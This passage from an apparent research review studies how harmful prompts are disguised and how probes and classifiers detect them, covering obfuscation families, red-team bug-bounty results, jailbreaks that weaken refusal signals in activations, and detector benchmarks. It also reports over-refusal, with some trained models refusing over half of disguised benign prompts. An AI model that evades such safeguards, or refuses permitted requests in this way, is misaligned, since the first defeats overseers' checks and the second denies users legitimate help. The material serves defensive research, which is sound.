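Here w_j is the feature's weight in a probe trained on all the datasets, and w_j^(−i) is its weight when dataset i is left out. The minimum comes from the dataset whose removal lowers the ratio most. For example, if a feature has a weight of 2.0 with all datasets, 1.8 without dataset A and 0.1 without dataset B, the ratios are 0.9 and 0.05, so its retention is 0.05. A negative value would mean that the feature switched from indicating malicious prompts to indicating benign ones, or the reverse.

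Fomin counts a feature as a dataset shortcut if its retention is below 0.5. By this standard, 14 of the 50 most heavily weighted features (28%) were shortcuts for Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 44% for Gemma-3-27B. The cut-off is a judgement, and raising it from 0.3 to 0.7 increases the share from 14% to 56%.

Eight of the 14 Llama shortcuts did little to separate malicious from benign prompts in general and mainly identified particular datasets, as email formatting identifies a collection of company emails. The other six were active much more often on malicious prompts, so comparing how often they occur in each class would not have exposed them as shortcuts. Their link with the label still depended on particular datasets, and one kept only 3% of its weight when a single dataset was missing.

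A feature can have low retention without being a shortcut. When several features carry similar information, a new probe can shift weight from one to another without changing its predictions. A feature that reflects a real attack technique will also lose weight if the only dataset with many examples of that technique is left out. Fomin found that removing all 14 shortcut features changed the pooled AUROC by only 0.1 points because other features compensated. He does not claim that the shortcuts cause the gap.

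He also trained a classifier to identify which dataset a prompt came from. It was right 96.6% of the time with the sparse features and 89.1% with the raw activations, so a probe could easily use dataset identity as a shortcut. These results don't show that a probe does so, because datasets differ in content as well as formatting, and a classifier could identify many of them by subject alone.

Fomin made a more direct measurement by calculating how much of the harm probe's weight vector lies along the 16 directions in activation space that best distinguish the datasets. The share was 9.2%, against 0.4% for 16 random directions. The overlap is much greater than chance would produce, but more than 90% of the vector lies outside those 16 directions.

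### Attempts to close the gap

Some of the activation directions that identify a dataset evidently also help to identify an attack, so removing them can make a detector worse. Fomin projected the 16 dataset-identifying directions out of the activations and retrained the probes. Average performance on unseen datasets fell by 1.75 points, while removing random directions made almost no difference. The effect varied widely between datasets, with results improving by 21.4 points on a dataset of malicious emails and falling by 34.4 on a dataset of injected tool outputs.

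Six other standard remedies did little better:

| Method | Change on unseen datasets, in points |
|---|---|
| Training a network so that a second classifier cannot recover the dataset | +0.4 |
| Giving small datasets more weight, in full proportion | −1.0 |
| Giving small datasets more weight, in a milder form | −0.5 |
| Balancing categories of attack | −0.8 |
| Balancing harmful and benign examples | −0.1 to 0.0 |
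| Setting shortcut features to zero (Gemma-3-27B) | +0.7 |

More powerful classifiers did not solve the problem either. On Llama-3.1-8B, a two-layer neural network had a pooled AUROC of 0.841 on unseen datasets, compared with 0.912 for the linear probe. Fomin describes the tuning of the seven remedies as reasonable but not exhaustive, so a better-tuned version of one of them might still work.

All seven remedies reuse the same prompts. They can change how much each example counts or which features the probe may use, but they can't add examples that the data lack. If a style of writing occurs only in harmful prompts, the probe can't learn from any reweighting of them that benign requests can have the same style. It needs new data, such as benign prompts disguised in the same ways as the harmful ones.

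## How are obfuscated prompts built, and how do they differ from clean benchmark data?

Most obfuscated prompts in test sets start as plainly worded harmful requests, like those in AdvBench or HarmBench. A program, a language model or a person then disguises the request. Researchers also collect disguised prompts from chatbot users and red-teamers, who attack a system to find its weaknesses.

Two problems can make a detector's score on such prompts misleading. Disguising a harmful prompt can remove the dangerous request along with the harmful wording, yet the prompt is still labelled harmful. If researchers disguise only the harmful prompts, a detector can also get a perfect score by recognising the disguise, which is another case of shortcut learning.

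### Six families of concealment

Obfuscation methods fall roughly into six families.

| Family | How it conceals the request | What a reader sees |
|---|---|---|
| Encoding | Symbols, a cipher or another notation replace ordinary text | Text that looks scrambled or technical |
| Rewording or translation | Other words, or another language, carry the same meaning | A fluent request without the expected vocabulary |
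| Fictional or professional framing | A story, role or job gives the request an innocent-looking reason | A request that seems to belong to its setting |
| Splitting | Several parts each hold a piece of the request | Fragments that look harmless on their own |
| Burial in long context | Unrelated material surrounds the request | A plain request that makes up a tiny share of the text |
| Escalation over turns | A conversation starts innocently and becomes harmful by degrees | A harmless opening, then messages that depend on earlier ones |

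These families are hard to detect for different reasons. A detector has to decode an encoded request, whereas for a split request or an escalating conversation it has to combine information from several places. A buried request keeps its original wording, but the detector has to notice one passage among thousands. High recall on one family is therefore weak evidence of high recall on another.

Attackers often combine these families of methods. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a bug-bounty programme that Anthropic ran on a guarded version of Claude. Participants tried encoding, role-play, splitting a larger task into innocent-looking parts and gradual escalation, among other methods. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024), a study of jailbreaks in real chat logs, found that the average jailbreak prompt combined more than six "tactics". These tactics are much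 narrower than the families and include small tricks of style and formatting.

Some attacks disguise the answer as well as the request. Cunningham and colleagues found that attackers could get a model to reply in coded language that a classifier reading only the reply could not interpret. The researchers responded with a classifier that reads each reply together with its prompt.

Jailbreak collections usually include both obfuscated attacks and attacks that leave the request readable. For example, some attacks in the Gemini researchers' set of existing jailbreaks only add a string of characters to the end of a request, so a single recall figure for the set covers both concealed and visible requests.

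### Fixed transformations and rewriting by language models

The simplest way to build obfuscated prompts is to write a program that takes any text and returns a disguised version. This takes little work and is repeatable, and a program that only re-encodes text can't make the request milder. But every prompt it produces has the same format, which a detector can learn from a few examples.

Sharma and colleagues built a test set by applying combinations of many transformations to ten questions about chemical weapons. The transformations included ciphers, translation, rewriting by a language model, published jailbreaks and attacks from Anthropic's internal testing. Some of these also appeared in the classifiers' training data, so the researchers set aside 5,681 attempts that used only transformations absent from it.

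The 5,681 attempts are a good test of unfamiliar disguises but a narrow test of content, because they cover only ten questions. Each question has 568 attempts on average, so a classifier that handles one question badly will probably fail on many attempts at once. The attempts are therefore not independent, and a confidence interval that treats them as independent will be too narrow.

Researchers can ask a language model to rewrite a harmful request, which gives more varied and natural text. In the Gemini study, for example, Gemini 2.5 Pro turned each short attack into a narrative that naturally included the request. However, the model can change the request's meaning, and a model with safety training may refuse the task or tone the request down. Sharma and colleagues avoided refusals by using a "helpful-only" model, which is trained to be helpful but not trained to refuse.

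### Prompts from users and red-teamers

The transformations researchers devise may not resemble what people try. *WildTeaming at Scale* therefore starts from two public collections of chatbot conversations, LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat. The WildTeaming researchers, mainly at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, selected single-turn conversations in which OpenAI's moderation tool had flagged either the prompt or the response. They sent these prompts to a lightly safety-trained model and kept the roughly 16,850 that drew an answer Llama Guard classified as harmful.

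The researchers read about 200 of the prompts in the chat logs by hand and defined 35 tactics. GPT-4 then searched the whole set for these tactics and for new ones, and found 105,438 instances. Grouping near-identical definitions left 5,688 distinct tactics. The researchers applied the same analysis to three public datasets for safety training, where prompts used only about two tactics each. Training data of that kind would not prepare a detector for the more heavily disguised prompts in the chat logs.

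However, the collection includes only conversations in which the moderation tool flagged the prompt or the answer, so it misses the best-concealed attacks, where both looked harmless. Mined data therefore probably overrepresent disguises that existing tools can partly detect.

Red-teamers supply attacks against a particular system. For Anthropic's programme, Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people and estimate that 183 actively took part. Participants tried to find one method that would get answers to ten dangerous questions, and could earn up to $15,000 per report. They submitted 113 reports. Such prompts come from people with a strong reason to succeed, but they reflect the system those people attacked and how it scored success. According to Sharma and colleagues, the highest-scoring reports mainly exploited the grading. Some participants turned the question into a much more innocent one,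 and others obtained answers so long that they matched the grader's criteria.

### Synthetic data from a written policy

All of these methods start from harmful requests, but public benchmarks may contain few on the subject a developer cares about. Sharma and colleagues generate their own from a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. For chemical weapons, it forbids content such as how to acquire restricted chemicals but permits content such as explanations of high-school chemistry.

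The process has several steps:

1. A helpful-only model writes requests that cover every category on both lists.
2. The same model writes harmful and harmless answers to them.
3. Another prompted model removes any refusals that slipped in.
4. Automated transformations, such as translation, paraphrase and known jailbreak techniques, produce further versions of the requests and answers.

Each example takes its label from the category the model was writing for, so nobody has to label them one by one. If the developer adds a category to the policy, the process can generate data for it. Sharma and colleagues used the data to train language models as classifiers, but point out that it could also train linear probes.

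In one experiment, Sharma and colleagues found that including synthetic harmless examples in training improved robustness by more than 40% over using a fixed pool of ordinary benign text alone. They argue that these examples help the classifier separate harmful requests from the benign ones that determine its threshold. If harmless chemistry questions score highly, the threshold has to rise to let them through, and more attacks then pass as well.

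Labels taken from a policy can still be wrong. Sharma and colleagues also had a model invent new attacks, and the resulting data helped when they trained the classifiers in the bug-bounty system. They left this kind of data out when training the later chemical-weapons classifiers because the supposedly benign examples were too close to the forbidden categories and made the labels noisier.

### Checking that a rewritten prompt is still harmful

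In a clean benchmark, anyone can read a request and see what it asks for. A rewritten request is harder to label correctly, because it keeps the original's label even though the rewrite may have changed the meaning. Suppose 20 of 100 harmful requests become harmless when rewritten. A detector that flags only the 80 that are still harmful has perfect recall, but its measured recall will be 80%. The error can also favour a detector that flags all 100 because it recognises the rewriting style. Its measured recall will be 100%, and its 20 false positives will be counted as correct detections.

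Sharma and colleagues took a random sample of prompts written by human participants in Anthropic's bug bounty and gave them to a helpful-only model with no safeguards. Only about 16% drew an answer at least half as detailed as the model's usual answer to the original question. The researchers think the participants had changed the meaning of the questions to get past the classifiers. Labelling every prompt in the sample as a successfully disguised dangerous question would therefore mislabel many of them.

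One check is to classify the rewritten prompts. WildTeaming uses two small classifiers, one to reject prompts that have drifted off topic and one to reject prompts that no longer pose much risk. In attacks on the model Vicuna-7B, this filtering left the share of requests for which a working attack was eventually found at 95.1%, but cut the average number of attempts from 3.64 to 2.46. The classifiers evidently removed many rewrites that would not have worked. But a classifier that judges the disguised text could miss a well-hidden request, and would then reject some of the prompts that a test most needs.

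Checking the model's answer avoids this difficulty. For their main test set, Sharma and colleagues discarded any prompt that didn't get a harmful answer from a helpful-only model. Kramár and colleagues use a similar check on their narrative rewrites. A grader compares the model's answer to the rewrite with the answer that a Gemini version without safety training gave to the original request. The rewrite counts as a successful attack only if it gets past the monitor and its answer is at least as harmful as that baseline, so a rewrite with a milder request shouldn't count.

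Checking whether the answer is harmful is a stricter test than checking whether the request is. If a safety-trained model refuses a disguised request, the answer is harmless, though the request may be as dangerous as before. Sharma and colleagues largely removed this ambiguity by using a helpful-only model. If researchers discard prompts that fail the answer check, they measure recall only on confirmed attacks. Keeping those prompts in the test set and counting them as unsuccessful attacks lowers the reported attack success rate, even when the detector missed them.

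Filtering can greatly change how difficult a dataset appears. On the bug-bounty sample, which had no such filter, Claude with ordinary safety training but no classifiers gave qualifying answers to about 14% of prompts. On the filtered chemical-weapons set, a newer Claude model without classifiers gave qualifying answers to 86%. The questions, attacks and grading rules also differed, so filtering doesn't explain the whole gap. Neither number measures how vulnerable Claude is in general, and a paper that reports only one of them could mislead readers.

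### When the disguise makes the model less capable

A prompt can also fail the answer check because the model couldn't follow it. The model has to undo the disguise while it solves the problem, and sometimes it has to disguise its answer too. In Cunningham and colleagues' GPQA test, the two attacks split the question into parts and disguised the output, and they cut accuracy from 74.2% to 32.3% and 49%.

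The loss is larger than these figures suggest, because GPQA questions have four options and guessing alone would give about 25%. If p is the measured accuracy, and the model guesses at random whenever it doesn't know the answer, the share of questions it really solves is

k = (p − 0.25) / 0.75

This gives about 66% without a disguise, 10% under the more damaging attack and 32% under the other. Assuming random guessing is crude, but the estimates show that an attacker who used the more damaging method would lose most of the model's scientific ability.

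Cunningham and colleagues still consider such attacks a concern because the loss varied so much between the two. An attacker might find a disguise that impairs the model less and still gets past the safeguards.

Capability loss also complicates tests of probes. If a model can't decode a request, its activations may not represent the harmful meaning, and a probe may miss the request for that reason. Such a miss does little harm, since the model can't give a useful answer. A better test would report recall separately for prompts that the model can decode. The result would apply only to that model. A more capable model might decode prompts that an older one couldn't, so test sets filtered with the older model need to be checked again.

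### The four-cell design

Even with perfect labels, a test needs obfuscated benign prompts as well as plain ones. Tests usually compare obfuscated harmful requests with plain benign ones, which differ in both harm and obfuscation. Separating the effects of the two requires four groups of prompts: plain harmful, plain benign, obfuscated harmful and obfuscated benign.

WildJailbreak, the dataset that accompanies *WildTeaming at Scale*, has this design. Its training set contains about 262,000 prompts, each with a model response.

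| | Harmful | Benign |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 50,050 | 50,050 |
| Obfuscated | 82,728 | 78,706 |

GPT-4 wrote the plain harmful requests, which cover 13 categories of risk. It also wrote the plain benign prompts, with instructions to make them share keywords with unsafe requests or discuss sensitive subjects harmlessly, so they are hard negatives rather than everyday questions. GPT-4 and Mixtral-8×7B then rewrote plain prompts into obfuscated ones using tactics from the chat logs, with two to seven tactics for each harmful prompt. The benign prompts went through the same framework, so they look like jailbreaks but contain no harmful request. *WildGuard* (2024), which describes a guard model and its training data, uses the same framework to disguise both harmful and benign prompts.

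An invented example shows why all four groups are necessary. Suppose each group has 100 prompts, and a detector flags every disguised prompt and nothing else. Its flags don't indicate whether a prompt is harmful.

| | Harmful prompts flagged | Benign prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
| Obfuscated | 100 of 100 | 100 of 100 |

When the harmful test prompts are obfuscated and the benign ones are plain, the detector has 100% recall, a 0% false positive rate and an AUROC of 1. If the benign prompts are also obfuscated, recall stays at 100%, but the false positive rate rises to 100% and AUROC falls to 0.5. On a clean benchmark, where every prompt is plain, the detector flags nothing.

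Subtracting the false positive rate from recall within each row isolates the effect of harm, because the prompts in a row share the same form. Here the difference is zero in both rows, so harm has no effect on the detector. In the benign column, disguising the prompts raises the share flagged from 0% to 100%. Real detectors will usually respond to both harm and disguise, and the same subtractions show how much each contributes.

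WildTeaming reports a similar result from fine-tuning Llama 2 7B on different parts of its dataset, together with general instructions. The fine-tuned models are chat models that learn when to refuse, rather than detectors, but the test has the same structure. The plain benign prompts in this table come from XSTest.

| Safety data used in training | Harmful answers to obfuscated harmful prompts | Refusals of plain benign prompts | Refusals of obfuscated benign prompts |
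|---|---|---|---|
| All four groups | 1.7% | 8.8% | 1.6% |
| Both harmful groups | 0.2% | 10.0% | 54.4% |
| Obfuscated harmful only | 1.0% | 7.2% | 54.8% |
| Both plain groups | 57.5% | 6.4% | 1.2% |

The model trained only on obfuscated harmful prompts almost never gives a harmful answer, but it refuses more than half of the benign prompts that look like jailbreaks. XSTest didn't reveal this problem, even though researchers designed it to expose over-refusal, because its prompts are plain. The model refuses fewer XSTest prompts than the model trained on all four groups does.

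Adding obfuscated benign prompts to the training data may also help a model resist unfamiliar attacks. On a separate collection of human-written jailbreaks, attacks succeeded 44.3% of the time against the model trained on obfuscated harmful prompts alone, and 16.0% of the time against one trained on both harmful and benign obfuscated prompts. Perhaps the benign examples stopped the model from relying on the style of the training prompts, though differences in the amount of safety data could also have contributed.

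WildJailbreak's held-out test set is less balanced than its training set, with 2,000 obfuscated harmful prompts and 250 obfuscated benign ones. By the formula in the first section, a tester needs 299 benign examples with no false alarms to claim with 95% confidence that the false positive rate is at most 1%. The 250 benign prompts are enough to reveal a detector that flags half of all obfuscated prompts, but too few to show that a detector is ready for deployment.

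### Obfuscation that counts as a violation

Some developers block certain disguises regardless of what they contain. Sharma and colleagues instruct their input classifier to flag any attempt to teach the model a cipher or a new language, and any conversation too obscure for the classifier to understand. Flagging an innocent puzzle in a home-made code is therefore correct under this policy, but a false positive in a test that labels prompts by harm.

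Banning certain disguises outright can be sensible for a narrow and very dangerous subject, since few people need to discuss chemistry in cipher. A ban is harder to justify for translation, fiction or long documents, which have many ordinary uses. Recall on encoded prompts doesn't show that a classifier enforcing such a ban recognised a harmful request. Comparing this classifier with a probe that detects harm requires separate results for the banned disguises.

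### The nine test conditions in the Gemini study

The Gemini study is about detecting requests that would help with cyberattacks. It has five harmful test conditions and four benign ones. The table pairs each harmful condition with the benign data most like it.

| Harmful condition | How the researchers built it | Most similar benign condition |
|---|---|---|
| Short attacks | Security experts selected and labelled requests of under 10,000 tokens | Short hard negatives, also labelled by experts, and ordinary short prompts |
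| Multi-turn attacks | Synthetic conversations begin innocently and become explicitly malicious | Synthetic security conversations that never become malicious |
| Long-context attacks | Short harmful requests appear at various places among large amounts of public code | Ordinary coding requests with large amounts of public code |
| Existing jailbreaks | Fixed transformations change each short attack | None |
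| Narrative rewrites | Gemini 2.5 Pro builds a story around each short attack | None |

In the long-context pair, the benign prompts average more than 900,000 tokens, and the researchers made the harmful ones in a similar way, so a detector can't succeed just by flagging long prompts. It could still tell them apart by subject, because the benign requests are about ordinary programming rather than security. The multi-turn pair controls for subject better, because the benign and harmful conversations both discuss security, and only the harmful ones turn malicious.

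The existing jailbreaks and narrative rewrites have no benign counterparts, because nobody applied the same transformations to innocent security questions or asked Gemini to build similar stories around them. For these two conditions, the study measures how often a detector misses an attack, but not how often it would flag a harmless prompt in the same style. A detector that flagged every elaborate story would do well on the narrative rewrites, and the four benign conditions might not expose this flaw.

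Training used traffic from one Google product, while the ordinary short prompts used for validation and testing came from another. The validation prompts, which set the threshold, had nothing to do with coding, and the test prompts were all about coding. These shifts in source and subject make the test harder and affect the false positive rate on these prompts.

The number of prompts in some conditions is uncertain. The paper lists 918 short attacks, 320 multi-turn attacks and 1,718 long-context attacks in the test data. Elsewhere it says that 1,711 of the original 2,147 long-context attacks were removed because they shared harmful requests with the training data, which left 436. The reported error rates suggest even smaller sets of 431 short, 259 multi-turn and 231 long-context attacks, since nearly all of the rates are exact multiples of 1/431, 1/259 and 1/231 respectively.

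The same arithmetic gives 149 short hard negatives and 61 multi-turn ones, which the list of dataset sizes omits. With only 61 conversations, each false alarm changes the false positive rate by 1.6 percentage points. The existing-jailbreak condition is much larger, with 17,108 prompts, but these come from at most 918 requests, so it has far fewer independent examples than prompts.

### Varying the goal and the framing separately

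The Gemini conditions change many things at once. For example, a long-context attack differs from a narrative rewrite in length, style and the position of the request, so a difference in recall between them could have several explanations. Farzam and colleagues built GoalFrameBench to change one thing at a time, using groups of prompts that share either a goal or a framing, but not both.

The harmful prompts start from a published set of jailbreaks that a language model produced by repeatedly revising requests. Farzam and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 to keep the framing of each prompt and replace the goal, then to keep the goal and write new framings. They did the same with benign prompts from JailbreakBench. This gave 5,286 prompts, and adding a plain version of each goal, without framing, brought the total to 6,269.

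The researchers then paired the prompts. Prompts in a goal pair share a goal but have different framings, while prompts in a framing pair share a framing but have different goals. One goal with ten framings gives 10 × 9 / 2 = 45 goal pairs, so a modest number of prompts is enough to form 86,824 goal pairs and 89,419 framing pairs. A network trained on these pairs can learn what stays the same in the activations when only the framing changes.

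This design could help explain a detector's errors. If a detector flags a goal in one framing but misses it in another, the framing is the likely cause. However, the goal and framing can't always be varied independently. Farzam and colleagues acknowledge that not every goal fits every framing. Changing the goal can therefore force small changes in the framing. GPT-4.1 also wrote most of the prompts, which may give them a common style that human attacks lack.

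GoalFrameBench's four quadrants record which factor the researchers held fixed and whether that factor came from a harmful or a benign seed, so they differ from WildJailbreak's four groups. A prompt that combines a jailbreak's framing with a new goal could be harmful or benign, depending on the goal. To test for false positives on disguised benign prompts, a researcher would need to select prompts with benign goals in jailbreak framings and label them benign. This test is particularly important for FrameShield, the detector that Farzam and colleagues trained on the dataset, because FrameShield detects unusual framings rather than harmful goals.

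Farzam and colleagues did not release the full corpus with the paper, so other researchers can't yet check its labels or use it to compare detectors.

### Clean and obfuscated data compared

The differences between the two kinds of data affect what a good result means.

| | Clean benchmark | Obfuscated data |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | States the harmful request openly, often with typical verbs and vocabulary | Encodes, rewords, frames, splits or buries the request |
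| Length | Usually a sentence or two | From one message to whole conversations or about a million tokens |
| Label certainty | High, because a reader can see what the prompt asks for | Lower, because a rewrite can lose the harm or become too hard for the model to follow |
| Benign counterpart | Usually everyday requests from another dataset | Often plain benign prompts; ideally benign requests with the same disguise |
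| What a high score shows | The detector separates these harmful and benign collections, perhaps by vocabulary or source | Against plain benign prompts, it recognises harm, the disguise or both; against benign prompts with the same disguise, it separates harmful from benign requests in the families tested |

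## Can hidden states reveal a concealed harmful request?

Activations often contain a trace of a concealed harmful request. Whether a probe detects it depends on how the request is disguised, the token and layer the probe reads, and the attacks in its training data.

### What has to be true for a probe to work

A model must interpret a concealed request correctly to answer it, so a probe could in principle detect the request in the model's activations.

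For a probe to detect a concealed harmful request, the activations must encode that the request is harmful, as well as what it is about, at the token and layer the probe reads. They must also encode this harmfulness along the direction the probe learned in training, often from undisguised requests. A jailbreak can get past the probe if any of these conditions fails.

*Before the Last Token* (2026) compares how well probes detect the same requests with and without a disguise. It uses probes on the last prompt token of three models, from the Llama, Mistral and OLMo 3 families. The probes caught 99.2% to 99.8% of plain requests from AdvBench, 96.2% to 100% of those from HarmBench, and most of those held out from a third benchmark, SORRY-Bench. But they missed a substantial share of the same SORRY-Bench requests when these were wrapped in jailbreak templates.

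Wang and colleagues' probes failed on plain requests from unfamiliar datasets. The probes discussed here handled unfamiliar datasets well, so the wrapping must have caused their drop in performance.

### How jailbreaks change the activations

*JailbreakScope* (He, Wang and colleagues, USENIX Security 2026) examines which jailbreaks have this effect. Like the earlier JailbreakLens study, it covers seven jailbreak methods and five models. These are versions of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Vicuna from 2023 or 2024, with 7 to 13 billion parameters.

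The researchers had GPT-4 write a safe counterpart to each of 200 AdvBench requests. For example, a question about stealing personal information became one about protecting it. These counterparts are a better control than everyday instructions because the prompts in each pair share a topic and a form. The researchers trained three kinds of probe on 70% of the pairs and tested them on the rest. On Llama-2-7B, all three were close to 99% accurate from about the tenth layer onwards.

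When He and colleagues ran the probes on jailbreak prompts, the probes classified most of them as safe in roughly the first ten layers. They take this as evidence that the jailbreaks share a core mechanism. This evidence is weak because the probes only become accurate at around the tenth layer. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) gives another reason for caution about early layers. Its early-layer probe separated two harmless collections of text (AUROC 0.866) better than it separated harmful from benign prompts (0.643), so it mostly detected topic. A mid-layer probe was much better at detecting harm (0.933), though it also separated the two harmless collections (0.792).

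The jailbreaks differed in roughly the last ten layers. On Llama-2-7B, three methods looked safe in every layer. One encrypts the request, and the other two embed it in another task or in nested fiction. Two others, which refine prompts automatically over many rounds, looked safe early on but harmful by the final layers.

The three methods that looked safe throughout were also the most successful against this model. They worked on 36% to 41% of requests, compared with 23% to 30% for the other four. That is a problem for a detector, but on Vicuna-7B, two of the three were the least successful methods.

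The results for the refined prompts are more encouraging. The model often answered these prompts even though its late layers still classified them as harmful, so a probe could have caught attacks that refusal training did not stop.

However, it isn't clear that these probes measure harm. He et al. translated each probe's direction into the words it makes the model more likely to produce. For two of the three probes, the safe direction favoured words that open answers, such as "Sure" and "certain", and the harmful direction favoured words that open refusals, such as "cannot" and "Sorry". If the probes mainly detect that a model is about to refuse, they will tend to classify a successful jailbreak as safe, even if the activations also represent the harm.

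The researchers also measured two attention heads (small parts of the attention component) in Llama-2-7B, one that promotes refusal and one that promotes compliance. They scaled the measurements so the refusal head scores 1 on ordinary harmful prompts and the compliance head scores 1 on safe prompts.

| Prompt | Refusal head | Compliance head |
|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | 1.00 | −0.02 |
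| Layered fiction | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| Request plus an optimised string of characters | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Role-play refined by evolutionary search | 0.76 | 0.02 |

The effects varied more across methods than He et al. suggest when they say that every method suppresses refusal and strengthens compliance. The optimised string left the refusal head's signal almost unchanged, and the refined role-play barely changed the compliance head's. A detector that checked only for a missing refusal signal would not detect the optimised string.

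Across the five models, the correlation between the probe's safety score and the combined change in the two kinds of component ranged from 0.64 to 0.79. Some of this correlation results from the method, because the researchers identified the components by their effect on words taken from the probes' directions.

### Harmfulness and refusal at different tokens

If a model's activations represent harmfulness and refusal separately, a jailbreak could remove one and leave the other. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found evidence of this separation in Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 chat models by comparing activations at the last token of the user's request with those at the last token of the chat template.

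Removing the template tokens that normally follow a request lowered Llama-3-8B's refusal rate on AdvBench from 96.0% to 58.9%. The other two models' rates fell from 100% to 85.3% and from 98.0% to 81.3%. The request was unchanged, so the models seem to form much of their refusal while processing the template.

To find out what each position represents, the researchers averaged the activations of harmful requests that the model had refused, and separately those of harmless requests that it had accepted. They then scored other requests by which average they were closer to:

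s(h) = cos(h, μ_refused harmful) − cos(h, μ_accepted harmless)

Here h is a request's activation vector, each μ is one of the averages, and cos is the cosine similarity, which measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction. A positive score means the request is closer to the refused harmful group.

Models usually refuse harmful requests and accept harmless ones, so most requests can't be used to tell whether hidden states reflect harmfulness or refusal. The two can be separated by looking at mistakes, where a model accepts a harmful request or refuses a harmless one. At the end of the user's request, the hidden states for accepted harmful requests were closer to the harmful group, and those for refused harmless requests were closer to the harmless group. At the end of the template, the hidden states grouped by whether the model refused the request.

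Zhao and colleagues used general instructions from Alpaca as harmless data, so the groups at the first position could reflect differences in dataset or vocabulary. The refused harmless requests make this less likely. They came from XSTest, whose prompts contain alarming words, yet their activations were closer to those of the Alpaca instructions than to those of harmful requests.

The researchers also tested whether the two directions have different effects. They gave a model a harmless request followed by a question about whether the request could cause harm, which the model would normally answer with "no". Shifting the activations along the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "yes", while shifting them along the refusal direction left it at "no". This is stronger evidence than grouping alone because it shows that the harmfulness direction affects how the model assesses a request,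 not just whether it refuses.

Zhao and colleagues report that certain jailbreaks reduce the refusal signal but leave the harmfulness signal largely intact. They tested optimised suffixes, persuasive rewording and jailbreak templates. Their detector, Latent Guard, uses the harmfulness signal and performed about as well as or better than Llama Guard 3 8B across these methods. Fine-tuning a model to accept harmful requests also had little effect on the harmfulness signal, so such a detector might keep working after someone removes the model's refusals.

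This may explain part of what He and colleagues saw. Jailbreaks that were classified as safe by probes with refusal-like directions might still be detectable as harmful at another token. *JailbreakScope* reports results only for the last token of each prompt, so it can't show whether this is true of the encrypted and fictional attacks. The end of the request is not necessarily the best position for every detector. Fomin's probe caught more of HarmBench at the end of the template than at the end of the request, but fewer malicious emails.

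### Harm that builds up over a conversation

An escalating conversation can spread a harmful request across several messages, so that no single message contains all of it. In *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks*, Husieva and Alvarez (2026) studied three automated methods for producing such conversations, on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. They took harmful and benign goals on matching topics, generated a conversation for each, and subtracted the average benign activation from the average harmful one to get a harmfulness direction.

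Harmful and benign conversations became easier to separate from the model's activations as they went on. Separation was best when the model processed the whole conversation as separate turns, and generally fell when the researchers removed the earlier turns or pasted the whole conversation into a single message. The activations therefore combined information from several turns, which is necessary for detecting split or escalating requests.

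Husieva and Alvarez suggest that the rise over time may also occur because later messages state the harmful intent more openly. If so, the probe detects the attack when it is no longer well concealed, and the first few turns may not contain the signal needed for an early warning.

The three attack methods also produced different harmfulness directions, each of which usually worked best on the method it came from. Directions transferred reasonably well between two of the methods, but less well to and from the third. A probe trained on one style of escalation might therefore miss harm in another, even if the activations represent it in both.

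### FrameShield and the separation of goal from framing

Another approach is to detect the disguise. Farzam and colleagues trained a small network to split a model's activations into two vectors, one for the prompt's goal and one for its framing. It learns from the GoalFrameBench pairs, in which two prompts share a goal or a framing but not both. The training objective adds three terms:

L = L_contrastive + 0.5 L_orth + L_recon

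The contrastive term pulls together the goal vectors of prompts that share a goal and pushes the others apart, and does the same for framing vectors. The second term penalises overlap between a prompt's goal and framing vectors. The third makes the network keep enough information in the two vectors to rebuild the original activation.

The vectors only partly separate a prompt's goal from its framing. On Llama-3-8B, the goal explained 37% of the variance in the goal vectors, and the framing explained 18%. In the framing vectors, the framing explained 22% and the goal 18%, so these vectors contain almost as much information about the goal as about the framing. Farzam and colleagues argue that complete separation is neither possible nor desirable, since some goals fit only some framings.

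FrameShield, the detector, uses the framing vectors of about 1,200 benign prompts. It finds the main directions in which these vectors vary, which together account for 80% of their variance, and ignores them. For a new prompt it measures how far the framing vector v lies from the benign average μ along the remaining directions:

s(v) = Σ (uᵢ·(v − μ))² / λᵢ

Here uᵢ is one of the remaining directions and λᵢ is the variance of the benign prompts along it. A deviation of three standard deviations from the average along one direction adds 9 to a prompt's score. FrameShield flags prompts that score above a threshold that 5% of benign prompts should exceed if their framing vectors follow a normal distribution.

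One version reads the last layer. The other reads the layer that best separates 125 benign prompts from 125 harmful ones, so it does use some harmful examples. The table gives accuracy on GoalFrameBench and includes for comparison JBShield, an earlier detector that checks the activations for concepts of toxicity and jailbreaking. For the "unseen goals" columns, Farzam and colleagues left some goal categories, such as fraud, out of the benign reference set and tested on those categories.

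| Model | JBShield | Last layer | Last layer, unseen goals | Selected layer | Selected layer, unseen goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 75% | 82% | 72% | 76% | 83% |
| Llama-2-7B | 73% | 58% | 69% | 80% | 72% |
| Vicuna-7B | 60% | 67% | 72% | 81% | 73% |
| Vicuna-13B | 63% | 76% | 79% | 81% | 59% |
| Mistral-7B | 71% | 79% | 67% | 76% | 83% |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 59% | 66% | 74% | 74% | 80% |
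| Qwen2.5-7B | 66% | 79% | 72% | 94% | 65% |
| Qwen3-4B | 70% | 76% | 73% | 89% | 75% |

The selected-layer version of FrameShield beats JBShield on every model when the goals are familiar. With unseen goals, its average falls from about 81% to 74%, and its best result, 94% on Qwen2.5-7B, drops to 65%. The last-layer version averages about 73% on familiar goals and 72% on unseen ones, so it is more stable but less accurate. Farzam and colleagues say FrameShield generalises to new goals "for free" because it relies on framing. The selected-layer results only partly support this claim. The familiar-goal figures are identical to the main results for the whole benchmark, so the familiar-goal and unseen-goal figures may not come from a strict split.

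Accuracy combines missed attacks and false alarms in one number. The paper also gives F1 scores, which combine recall with precision, and together the two allow a rough estimate of each error. If half the test prompts were harmful, then with recall R and false positive rate F,

accuracy = (1 + R − F) / 2 and F1 = 2R / (1 + R + F)

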